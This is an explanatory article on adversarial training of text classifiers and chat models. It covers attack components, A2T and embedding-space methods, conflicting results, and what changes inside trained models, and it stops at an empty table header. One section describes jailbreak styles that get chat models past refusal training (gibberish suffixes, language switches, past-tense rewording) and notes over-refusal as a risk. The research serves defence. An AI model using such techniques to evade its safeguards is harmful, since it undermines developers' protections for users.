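# What adversarially trained text models learn, and which attacks they resist

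## What is adversarial training of a text model, and what is still unknown about it?

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, a program alters some of the model's inputs until the model gets them wrong, and the model then trains on the altered inputs with the correct answers. Researchers developed the method for image recognition in the mid-2010s and soon applied it to text, first to classifiers, which sort texts into a few categories, and later to chat models, which have to refuse harmful requests. An adversarial example is an input that fools the model although a person would still read it correctly, and an attack is a procedure that produces such inputs.

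Much of the research on text uses film reviews, which a classifier labels positive or negative. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, labels the review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless", the same classifier labels the review negative with 100% confidence. Other attacks misspell a word or add a sentence. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) changed a classifier's label for a rave review from positive to negative by writing "beuatiful" for "beautiful". In an example from *T3* (2019), a classifier took a scathing restaurant review for a positive one after the attack added a sentence about chickens.

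Attacks that make the same kind of change form a family. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes to characters, to words, to whole sentences, and mixtures of these. Researchers draw the boundaries differently, though. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that applies 14 attack methods to standard language tasks, counts misspellings as word-level changes and puts examples written by people in a separate group. These differences affect what it means to claim that a model resists "other kinds" of attack.

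### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack is an open-source library designed around the observation that text attacks can be divided into the same four components. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey of attacks on individual words and characters, extends this scheme.

The goal defines what counts as a successful attack. Against a classifier, it is usually any wrong label, but sometimes one particular wrong label. For a translation system, it might be a translation in which every word has changed. The permitted changes, such as swapping a word for a thesaurus entry or a letter for a look-alike, produce candidate texts. The constraints rule out candidates that differ too much from the original. The search method determines which changes to try, and in what order.

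Text has no equivalent of a pixel change too small to see, so whether an altered text counts as an adversarial example depends mostly on the constraints it must satisfy. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort these constraints into four types: meaning, grammar, overlap in characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. In their example, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?", replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, and replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but looks tampered with. Not every attacker needs to satisfy all four constraints. Someone sharing a pirated PDF, for example, does not care whether readers notice the alterations.

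Software has to check these constraints, and it makes mistakes. TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative, and a human reader might well agree with the new label. In an evaluation, such an example makes the model look worse than it is. It does more harm in training, because the model learns to attach the old label to a text it no longer fits.

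Attacks have to search because there are usually too many altered versions of a text to test them all. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, note that a text with $N$ words and $M$ substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions. For a twenty-word review with twenty substitutes per word, that is roughly $10^{26}$. If at most two words may change, 76,400 versions remain, which is still a lot to test for one training example. Most attacks therefore search greedily. They rank the words by how much the model's answer depends on them, then work down the list, making the most damaging substitution for each word without revisiting earlier choices.

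The table breaks down five common attacks as Morris and colleagues implement them. All five can aim at any wrong label, and none changes function words such as "the". The word embedding in the first row assigns each word a vector (a list of numbers) so that related words lie close together.

| Attack | Permitted changes | Constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Swap a word for a neighbour in an embedding tuned for synonyms | Similar word vectors, same part of speech, similar sentence vectors | Greedy, important words first |
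| BAE | Swap a word for one that BERT predicts in its place | Similar sentence vectors | Greedy, important words first |
| PWWS | Swap a word for a synonym in WordNet, a lexical database | No further ones | Greedy, important words first |
| PSO | Swap a word using HowNet, a database of word meanings | No further ones | Particle swarm (many candidates improve in parallel) |
| DeepWordBug | Insert, delete, swap or replace characters | Few character edits | Greedy, important words first |

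TextFooler and DeepWordBug share a goal and a search method, although they belong to different families of attacks. BAE is in the same family as TextFooler but draws its replacement words from a different source.

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack makes the model fail. Yoo and Qi measure it by running each attack afresh on 1,000 test texts. Goyal and colleagues divide by the number of altered texts instead of the number of attempts. Their formula also works for replayed examples, which were made against an older model and then tried on the new one. With either formula, the same attack on the same model has a higher success rate if the similarity threshold is looser or the attack can query the model more often.

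### The training objective

Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of the text $x$. Adversarial training adds a second loss, on the altered text:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data, and $A(\theta, x, y)$ is the altered text that the attack finds against the current model. The label $y$ is the same in both terms. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the altered text counts, and Yoo and Qi set it to 1.

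Behind this formula stands a more ambitious one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on images, wrote the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part searches the allowed set $S$ for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, which is the attacker's problem. The outer part searches for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. For text, $x + \delta$ stands loosely for any permitted rewrite of $x$. The method is appealing because a model with a low enough worst-case loss resists every attack confined to $S$, including attacks not yet invented.

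Adversarial training has two limits. First, a real attack finds a change that raises the loss, but not necessarily the worst one, and a greedy search through $10^{26}$ candidates can miss many others. Low loss on the examples it finds therefore proves nothing about the rest. Proof requires a certificate, which has to come from other methods. Second, even a perfect solution covers only the changes in $S$. If $S$ contains only synonym swaps, the solution guarantees nothing about misspellings.

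### A2T, step by step

Yoo and Qi's A2T ("Attacking to Training") is a good procedure to examine closely because it is simple and they give every setting. It is a form of input-space training, which alters the text itself. They use it to train BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on film reviews, business reviews, and pairs of sentences where the model must decide whether one follows from the other.

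1. The model trains for one epoch, a full pass through the data, on unaltered text.
2. The program shuffles the training set and begins attacking texts from it, using the model as it now stands.
3. For each text, it computes how strongly the loss reacts to a small change in each word's vector. The size of this gradient is the word's importance. One forward and one backward pass through the model rank all the words at once, whereas TextFooler deletes each word in turn and runs the model again every time.
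4. Starting with the most important word, the program looks up its 20 nearest neighbours in a "counter-fitted" embedding, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. An ordinary embedding would happily offer "bad" as a neighbour of "good", since the two words occur in the same places.
5. It discards a candidate if the part of speech differs or if the cosine similarity of the two word vectors is below 0.8. A small language model, DistilBERT, compares the whole altered text with the original, and the similarity there must reach 0.9. At most 10% of the words may change.
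6. Among the survivors it keeps the one that leaves the model least confident in the correct label. If the model now answers wrongly, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the program goes on to the next word, up to a budget of 200 queries to the model.
7. When an attack fails, the program skips that text and tries another, until it has adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the training set or has run out of texts.
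8. The model trains for an epoch on the original data plus these examples, each with its original label. Steps 2 to 8 then repeat, for three adversarial epochs in all.

Image researchers make new adversarial examples for every small batch of data. Yoo and Qi make them once per epoch, because the attack needs its own helper models, which do not fit into a graphics card's memory alongside a large model in training. By the end of an epoch, the examples therefore target a slightly outdated version of the model.

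Yoo and Qi also test a variant, A2T-MLM, which replaces words with ones that BERT predicts could fill the same position. These replacements fit the sentence better but may not mean the same thing as the originals. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit after "The film was". When they evaluate a trained model with either attack, they raise the query budget to 2,000 so that the search is more thorough than in training.

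### Altering the vectors instead of the words

Embedding-space training avoids this slow search by shifting the word vectors that the model computes with, leaving the text unchanged. Because a vector, unlike a word, can change by a tiny amount, the gradient shows directly which way to shift it.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) applied adversarial training to text by shifting its word vectors, in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. A shifted vector generally doesn't correspond to any word, and an attacker who can only type presumably has no access to the vectors. They therefore proposed the method purely as regularisation, to make the classifier smoother and less prone to overfitting, and said they no longer intended it as a defence, though later researchers tested it as one. Because a model can make any fixed shift insignificant by learning very large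 word vectors, they normalised the vectors first.

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) describes the now common form of the training loop. The loop adds a small random shift $\delta$ to the word vectors, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If $\delta$ leaves a small ball around the original vectors, the loop projects it back in. After a few such steps, the loop updates the model's parameters using the clean loss plus the loss at the shifted vectors. Altinisik and colleagues take three steps and set the radius of the ball to 0.003. Reproducing such a run requires knowing the allowed set, the number of steps, the step size and the projection rule, and *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers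 to report them.

The loop comes in two versions, which differ in what they compare the shifted output with:

- PGD-AT (adversarial training by projected gradient descent) compares the model's output on the shifted vectors, $f(x+\delta)$, with the true label $y$.
- LDS (local distribution smoothness) compares $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(x)$, the model's own output on the clean text.

Suppose the model misclassifies a positive review as negative. PGD-AT pushes it towards "positive" everywhere in the ball. The smoothness term in LDS pushes it to keep predicting "negative" throughout the ball, and only the ordinary loss on the clean text pulls it towards the right answer. But the smoothness term needs no labels, so Miyato and colleagues could use a similar term on unlabelled reviews. LDS also needs the random start. With no shift, the outputs for the clean and shifted text are identical, so the difference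 between them is at its minimum, the gradient is zero, and the loop has no direction in which to step.

Altinisik and colleagues work out the difference on the smallest possible model, a line $y = \theta x$ fitted to data with a fixed shift $\delta$. Ordinary least squares gives $\theta = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2$. Adding the LDS term leaves the numerator as it is and adds $n\delta^2$ to the denominator, where $n$ is the number of data points. The shift appears only in the denominator, so it always flattens the line: a model that reacts less to its input also reacts less to a disturbance. Statisticians will recognise ridge regression. With PGD-AT the shift enters the numerator as well,

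$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i y_i(2x_i + \delta)}{\sum_i \big(x_i^2 + (x_i+\delta)^2\big)}$$

and the two effects can partly offset each other. A language model is not a straight line, of course, but the example makes plain that the two versions do not ask for the same thing.

### A different aim for chat models

For a classifier the aim is to keep the same label when the input changes a little. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, call this label invariance and contrast it with the aim for chat models, output safety: the model should not produce harmful content, whichever prompt happens to elicit it. A prompt that gets a chat model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse is a jailbreak. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, set up the corresponding contest, which amounts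 to

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; P_\theta(\text{help with } x \mid x')\Big]$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $S(x)$ the set of prompts $x'$ that an attacker can make out of it, and $P_\theta$ the probability that the model, given the prompt $x'$, produces an answer that helps with the request.

The formula no longer contains a correct label, because either a flat refusal or an explanation of why the request is a bad idea is acceptable. The attacks are also less constrained. An altered film review has to keep its meaning, or the old label no longer applies, and it should look natural. A jailbreak may end in gibberish, switch to another language or put the request in the past tense. Akhondzadeh and colleagues still require the harmful intent to survive the rewriting, while Hu and colleagues treat prompts mainly as triggers, whose meaning can change. The set of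 inputs to defend against is therefore far larger than a list of synonyms, and much harder to write down.

Searching through altered prompts is also expensive, which is why Zhang, Birrell and Ebrahimi (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, build on the embedding-space route, known for chat models as continuous adversarial training. In the form that Hu and colleagues use, the loss is

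$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x+\delta)$$

with $y$ now standing for a harmful answer. The shift $\delta$ raises this quantity and training lowers it, which moves the model away from the harmful answer and towards the refusal. Hu and colleagues do away with the small ball altogether and limit the shift only by the number of steps.

Neither formula for chat models penalises a model that refuses everything. A classifier that labels every review positive has perfect label invariance, but the loss on clean text rules it out. For chat models, Hu and colleagues add a term that keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to those it gave before the training. One has to measure separately how well such a term prevents over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

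### Three open questions

Goyal and colleagues end their survey with recommendations for future work, one of which concerns how little anyone can explain about adversarially trained models. They ask how adversarial examples improve performance, whether the list of adversarial examples is exhaustive, and whether the model can defend against any type of attack or only specific types.

A lower loss on altered reviews does not settle the first question, because the model could have achieved it in several ways. It might have learned that "spotless" and "perfect" mean much the same, or to rely less on any single word. It might also have learned patterns specific to one attack, such as slightly odd synonyms, which would be of little use against other attacks. The second question is trivial for individual sentences, since nobody can list $10^{26}$ versions of one review, but it is interesting for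 kinds of change. The survey suggests an answer to the third question a page earlier, where it states that adversarial training makes a model highly robust to a certain kind of attack but leaves it vulnerable to types it was not trained on.

Testing that statement requires distinguishing seen attacks from unseen ones. A seen attack is a procedure that the training used, even if it now produces different sentences. Running A2T again on a model trained with A2T, for example, will produce new sentences chosen for that model's current weaknesses. An unseen attack is one that the training did not use, though it may share parts with one that it did. TextFooler is unseen for an A2T-trained model, although both attacks take their synonyms from the same kind of embedding and check parts of speech. PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, differs somewhat more from A2T, and DeepWordBug, which misspells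 words, differs more still. Yoo and Qi call it hardly surprising that training helps against the attack it used, and they also test their models with four attacks from the literature, all of which substitute words.

How the test is run matters as much as which attack it uses. Replayed examples are easier for a model to resist than a fresh attack, because they were made to fool a different model. Mądry and colleagues likewise treat an attacker without direct access to the network as weaker than one who can use its gradients. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a model trained with A2T, an adaptive attacker might try the twenty-first nearest synonym, accept word pairs with a similarity of 0.75, or misspell words instead of replacing them with synonyms.

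## How do adversarial examples improve a text model?

Training on altered reviews should make a classifier better at altered reviews. The effect on clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered text, is harder to predict and depends on why the examples help. The simplest explanation is that they add training data, which usually helps. They may also smooth the model's response, so that small changes in the input change its output less. They might also break a false link between a surface cue and a label. Suppose the word "flick" appears mostly in the negative reviews of a training set. An attack that changes "flick" to "film" produces a negative review without the cue, so the model has to rely on better evidence. Finally, some altered texts no longer fit their original label, and training on those should do harm. All four effects could occur at once, so the change in clean accuracy depends on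 how much each contributes.

### Two sets of results that disagree

Yoo and Qi found that A2T, their synonym-swapping procedure, slightly raised clean accuracy over ordinary training in six of eight cases across two models and four datasets. Both exceptions involved the sentence-pair task. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, BERT went from 93.97% to 94.49%. Cross-domain accuracy, measured on texts from a different source than the training data, also rose in six of eight cases. BERT trained on Yelp's business reviews went from 88.31% to 89.24% on IMDB. The largest change was a drop from 90.60% to 88.45% on Yelp, for BERT trained on Movie Reviews (MR), a set of about 8,500 single sentences.

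Altinisik and colleagues got the opposite result for A2T. They compared ordinary BERT with seven trained versions in three groups:

- Data augmentation creates extra texts before training, whether or not they fool the model. SSMBA masks words and lets a language model fill the gaps, and back-translation translates a text into another language and back.
- Input-space training uses A2T, its variant A2T-MLM, or BERT-Attack, which also takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions.
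- Embedding-space training uses PGD-AT or LDS, which shift the word vectors.

The table gives their accuracies in per cent and the training time on IMDB in minutes. An arrow means they trained on one dataset and tested on another.

| Training | IMDB | IMDB → Yelp | MR | MR → Yelp | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 79.0 |
| SSMBA | 93.49 | 91.17 | 85.24 | 87.72 | 112.8 |
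| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 210.5 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 1,600.5 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70 | 89.15 | 83.90 | 81.79 | 1,494.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 1,495.2 |
| LDS | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 163.4 |
| PGD-AT | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 158.2 |

All three input-space methods lost accuracy in every column, and PGD-AT gained in every column.

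The same procedure gained half a point in one laboratory and lost nearly a full point in another, although the training schedules look alike. Both groups trained for four epochs, and Altinisik and colleagues took A2T's settings from the original paper. They put the time needed to generate one adversarial example at six seconds, so the extra training time would be enough for about 15,000 examples, which matches three rounds at 20% of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews. They call their model "BERT-small" in their limitations section, but its baseline is within half a point of Yoo and Qi's.

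A2T fooled ordinarily trained BERT on IMDB in 42.9% of attempts in Yoo and Qi's experiments and 59.5% in Altinisik and colleagues', so either the models or the attacks must have differed. If Altinisik and colleagues' attack had looser constraints in practice, it would also have put more mislabelled texts into the training set.

Chance may account for some of the gap as well. Yoo and Qi's gain on IMDB amounts to 130 of 25,000 test reviews, and BERT's gain of 0.21 points on MR amounts to about two of 1,000 test sentences. Yoo and Qi trained each model three times, but neither group's accuracy table includes the variation between runs. The losses that Altinisik and colleagues report are harder to attribute to chance, since they recur across three attacks and four tests.

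### Is it just more data?

Yoo and Qi tested this by using SSMBA and back-translation to make about as many new examples as A2T did. BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 93.94% with SSMBA and 93.97% with back-translation, almost the same as with no extra data. The two methods did equally little for clean accuracy on IMDB in the other laboratory.

Yoo and Qi generated adversarial examples by attacking different shares of the training set, from none to all of it. Attacking 20% worked as well as attacking more, and it produced the most robust model. If adversarial examples helped mainly by adding data, five times as many examples should have helped more.

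When the program makes the examples seems to matter more for resistance to attack. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared examples from a single search before training with random word substitutions. The random ones worked better and took little computation. A single search finds the weaknesses the model has at that point, but training soon changes the model. Examples regenerated during training worked best of all, but made training 20 to 270 times slower than normal.

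### Wrong labels

Morris and colleagues compared a large set of adversarial examples with a smaller, higher-quality set. They made the smaller set with a stricter version of the TextFooler attack, which required closer synonyms and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. From the same 9,595 training sentences, the original attack produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict one produced 825. Human judges rated how well the changes preserved meaning on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "agree". The original attack averaged 3.37 on these sentences and the strict one averaged 4.18.

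They then added each set to the training data and fine-tuned BERT five times on each. The 7,382 loose examples slightly lowered clean accuracy, while the 825 strict ones slightly raised it. Neither set made the model noticeably more robust. The strict set was both cleaner and about one-ninth the size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of quality from the effect of size. Using a random sample of 825 loose examples would have controlled for size.

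Other researchers have measured how often attacks change a text's correct label. For *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, five people judged each of 5,581 altered texts, and only 67.6% of the texts kept their original label. One attack had replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Some of the mismatches must reflect ordinary disagreement, because people do not always agree with the labels of unaltered texts either. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), human raters generally disagreed that the substitutes preserved the meaning. The WordNet synonyms in PWWS scored worse in context than as isolated pairs, since a word's synonym often belongs to a different sense of it. Substitutions written by people can also change the label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for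 Text Classification* (2021), only 58% of the human-altered texts that fooled the classifier kept their intended sentiment.

Yoo and Qi also blame wrong labels for the drop in clean accuracy after training with A2T-MLM, which occurred in all eight of their comparisons. BERT fell to 93.05% on IMDB, and from 90.29% to 87.87% on sentence pairs. A2T-MLM's substitutes fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning, while the old label stays. RoBERTa's results fit this explanation. It is more accurate than BERT and resists A2T better, but it does worse against A2T-MLM. A more accurate model more often gives the new, correct label to a text whose meaning has changed, and the evaluation counts that as a failure.

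Altinisik and colleagues also attribute the accuracy losses in their own input-space models to wrong labels. They argue that back-translation and SSMBA rarely change a sentence's meaning because they take the whole sentence into account, whereas a search that swaps one word at a time often does change it. But in their results, A2T-MLM reduced accuracy on IMDB no more than A2T did, which is odd if bad substitutes are the main problem and A2T-MLM produces more of them.

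In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) attacked two older kinds of neural network with WordNet synonyms and asked people to label 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, people labelled 90% of the altered reviews correctly, against 92% of the originals. On AG's News, which sorts articles into four topics, they labelled 81% correctly, against 90% of the originals. The attack therefore spoiled more labels on AG's News, yet adversarial training gradually lowered clean accuracy only on IMDB. Label noise alone would have produced the opposite pattern, though the samples are too small to settle much.

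### Smoothing

PGD-AT changes no words, so its gains need another explanation, which is usually smoothing. Altinisik and colleagues compare PGD-AT with LDS using a one-variable regression, which shows how smoothing works and can be worked by hand with two data points.

Take the points $(1, 0.5)$ and $(2, 1)$, which lie exactly on a line through the origin with slope 0.5. Ordinary least squares finds that slope:

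$$\theta = \frac{1 \cdot 0.5 + 2 \cdot 1}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{2.5}{5} = 0.5$$

Now shift each $x$ by $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, with equal probability. Averaged over the two shifts, the squared error at a point is

$$\tfrac12\big(\theta(x+0.5)-y\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\theta(x-0.5)-y\big)^2 = (\theta x - y)^2 + 0.25\,\theta^2$$

because the cross terms cancel. PGD-AT adds this to the clean error, $(\theta x-y)^2$. The extra term in LDS does not involve the label, so LDS adds only $0.25\,\theta^2$. Summed over both points, the losses are

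$$\text{PGD-AT: } 2\sum(\theta x-y)^2 + 0.5\,\theta^2 \qquad\qquad \text{LDS: } \sum(\theta x-y)^2 + 0.5\,\theta^2$$

and setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\theta_{\text{PGD-AT}} = \frac{5}{10.5} \approx 0.476 \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{LDS}} = \frac{2.5}{5.5} \approx 0.455$$

Both methods reduce to least squares with a penalty on steep slopes, which statisticians call shrinkage. PGD-AT shrinks the slope about half as much because it counts the fit to the labels twice.

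This agrees with Altinisik and colleagues, who infer from their formulas that PGD-AT should follow least squares more closely than LDS. But the result depends on the shifts. If every shift is $+0.5$, PGD-AT gives $5.75/13.5 \approx 0.426$, which is further from least squares than LDS's 0.455. If every shift is $-0.5$, PGD-AT gives $4.25/7.5 \approx 0.567$, a steeper line than the original. Real adversarial training looks for the worst shift at each point, and PGD-AT then keeps the slope at exactly 0.5, because flattening the line moves it away from each point faster than it reduces the effect of the shift. The simulation by Altinisik and colleagues, with 25 runs at each of two noise levels, also gave mixed results. PGD-AT's slopes varied less between runs, but LDS came closer to the true slope at the higher noise level.

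In this example shrinkage only hurts, because the data contain no noise and 0.5 was the right answer. It helps when a model would otherwise fit chance patterns in its training data, which is more likely when the dataset is small. PGD-AT gained 1.32 points on the small MR dataset and 0.31 on the much larger IMDB, which fits this pattern, though two datasets are limited evidence.

If adversarial examples help by smoothing the model, smoothing it without them should also help. Bouri and Saoud (2025) tested this in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*. For each pair of an input and an output of a network layer, they compute an upper bound on how fast the output can change with the input. They add the sum of these bounds to the training loss, which penalizes sensitivity. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.2% for a convolutional network and from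 89.1% to 89.6% for a recurrent one, about as much as Yoo and Qi gained from A2T. But the recurrent network fell from 74.7% to 73.0% on a task with ten topics, and BERT stayed at 92.1% on IMDB.

A comparison of defences for BERT also supports the embedding-space results. PGD-K and FreeLB, which shift word vectors, had clean accuracies of 93.2% and 93.0%, about a percentage point above ordinary BERT. Smoothing is the best-supported explanation for better clean accuracy, though the gains are modest and some models don't improve.

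### False cues

A good test of the false-cue explanation would plant a cue in the training data and check whether adversarial training removes the model's reliance on it. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, did the first half of this. They wanted to know why some kinds of noise disturb a model more than others, and they suspected that it depends on how easily the model learns to spot the noise. They call this learnability and measure it as follows:

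1. They discard the real labels and give each text a 0 or a 1 at random.
2. They add one kind of noise, such as typos or digits in place of letters, to some of the texts labelled 1. The share ranges from 0.1% to 100%.
3. They train a model on the result. Since the labels are random, the noise is the only thing that predicts them.
4. They take the test texts labelled 1 and measure the model's accuracy on them with the noise and without it. Learnability is the difference. A model that relies entirely on the noise gets every noisy text right and every clean one wrong, for a score of 1.

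They repeated this for eight kinds of noise, four models and three datasets, and averaged over the different shares. On IMDB, replacing letters with digits was the easiest noise to spot, and adding or removing spaces was the hardest.

Then they returned to the real labels and measured how much accuracy an ordinarily trained model lost on noisy text, and how much it regained after training on noisy copies. Models lost more accuracy to noise that they could easily spot. The rank correlation between this learnability and robustness was −0.643 on IMDB, −0.821 on Yelp and −0.695 on pairs of questions from Quora. Training on noisy copies also helped more against such noise, with correlations of 0.756, 0.846 and 0.750.

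This is what one would expect if the training breaks false links between surface features and labels. When a model easily learns a surface feature, that feature may influence its answers, and training on noisy copies with both labels teaches the model that the feature doesn't predict the label. Another possible explanation is that models that lose more accuracy to noise have more to regain. A model that loses 20 points has ten times as much to regain as one that loses two. If training restores most of what each model lost, the second set of correlations follows from the first. Zhang and colleagues argue that room for improvement doesn't fully explain the results, but they also say that they have not established a causal link between learnability and robustness. They used random noise rather than noise chosen to fool the model, and they did not study clean accuracy.

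Accuracy on another domain is an indirect test of whether adversarial training removes false cues. A cue peculiar to film reviews should be of little use on restaurant reviews, so removing it should help a model trained on film reviews when it is tested on Yelp. With adversarial training, Yoo and Qi's BERT models gained 0.37 points on Yelp when trained on IMDB and lost 2.15 when trained on MR. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests, A2T lowered accuracy on Yelp both times, while PGD-AT, which replaces no words, raised it both times. These results give little support to the idea that swapping words improves a classifier by removing false cues.

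### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Too much smoothing can make a model less accurate, because a model that reacts less to every change in its input also reacts less to changes that should alter its output. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this trade-off between robustness and accuracy as the most studied limit on making models robust.

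In theory, training a classifier to resist small changes to its input need not move its decision boundary far from the best possible one. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows this for two classes and a classifier that can take any shape. If the attacker can move an input by at most $\varepsilon$, the distance between the two boundaries is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the best boundary is regular enough. The theorem concerns points in a continuous space, so it fits shifted word vectors better than swapped words, which can move a text a long way in one step.

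Adversarial examples may help a text model retain an earlier task. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT on hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias, with and without 10% adversarial examples. Right after each stage, the adversarially trained model was less accurate on the task it had just learned. It scored 75.8% against the ordinary model's 78.07% on hate speech, 69.23% against 69.48% on political bias, and 68.75% against 70.92% on gender bias. But at the end of the sequence, it scored 68.18% on political bias, while the ordinary model had dropped to 62.42%. With 1,000 test texts per task, the losses of about two points or less are within the range of chance, but the gap of almost six points probably is not. Testing each task only right after training on it would not have shown this gap.

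Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found little sign of a trade-off. They trained three kinds of model that score texts: retrievers, which find passages for a search query; rerankers, which order those passages; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. Shifting the word vectors during training raised the retriever's average score on its ordinary task from 57.0 to 58.1 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.2, while the reward model's score stayed at 63.3. Combining four kinds of adversarial training also raised the retriever's and reranker's scores, but lowered the reward model's slightly, to 62.9.

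Tamber and colleagues also report that most of these methods lowered the loss on clean text. But they chose the strength of the training to minimise this loss, so the reduction is weaker evidence than the task scores, which come from separate benchmarks. At the highest strength of the combined training, the reward model's loss on clean text was higher than with no adversarial training.

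## What changes inside a classifier that has been trained this way?

Accuracy and attack success rates depend only on a model's answers, so a classifier that has learned that "spotless" and "perfect" have similar meanings can score the same as one that has only learned to rely less on any single word. Telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation. Researchers have tried to do this by studying sentence vectors, the words that influence individual answers, single neurons, and the directions in which a network stores information.

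### Sentence vectors move closer together

BERT places a marker at the start of every text, and its final classification layer uses only the vector computed for this marker, which represents the whole text. Yoo and Qi compared the vectors of original texts with those of altered copies produced by six attacks: A2T, A2T-MLM, TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO. For each attack, the average distance between original and copy was smaller in BERT trained with A2T than in ordinary BERT. Yoo and Qi suggest that adversarial training makes a model robust by encouraging it to give the two texts similar vectors.

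This is close to restating the result. Suppose the final layer chooses between two labels by multiplying the sentence vector $h$ by a list of weights $w$. Replacing the text by its altered copy, with vector $h'$, changes the score by

$$w \cdot (h' - h) \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert h' - h \rVert$$

so a copy that stays close enough cannot change the label. A short distance is what robustness looks like one step before the answer. It is compatible with a model that has learned synonyms and with a model that has become less sensitive to words in general. Replacing "good" with "bad" would help to separate them, because a model that has learned synonyms should still move those two texts far apart.

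The choice of examples also favours the A2T-trained model. Every altered text in the comparison had already fooled ordinary BERT, so it had moved that model's vector far enough to change the label, but no text was selected for its effect on the A2T-trained model. A second copy of ordinary BERT, trained from a different random start, would probably show shorter distances on these texts too, but Yoo and Qi did not include one.

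Raw distances also depend on scale. If a network halves all its sentence vectors and doubles the weights of its final layer, every distance halves but its answers stay the same. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between two unrelated reviews would remove this problem.

### Explanations of single answers

Yoo and Qi also report that A2T makes models more interpretable. Their evidence comes from LIME, which explains one answer at a time. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing, records the model's confidence in its answer for each copy, and fits a linear formula to those scores with one weight per word. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. Yoo and Qi used 1,000 copies for each of 1,000 test texts.

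To check whether LIME had found the words that matter to the model, they deleted the most important word, then the two most important, and so on up to ten. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises how far the confidence falls. If $D_k$ is the average fall in the model's confidence in the correct label after the deletion of the $k$ most important words, then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_K}{K+1}$$

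Yoo and Qi set $K$ to 10.

Take the review "a dull, clumsy, boring film" and a classifier in which each adjective adds 1 to a score $s$ for "negative". The other words add nothing, and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The full review gets 95.3%. Deleting the adjectives one by one lowers this to 88.1%, 73.1% and 50.0%. With $K = 3$, the AOPC in percentage points is

$$\frac{7.2 + 22.2 + 45.3}{4} \approx 19$$

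Yoo and Qi's scores, evidently also in percentage points, include these:

| Model and training | Movie Reviews | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
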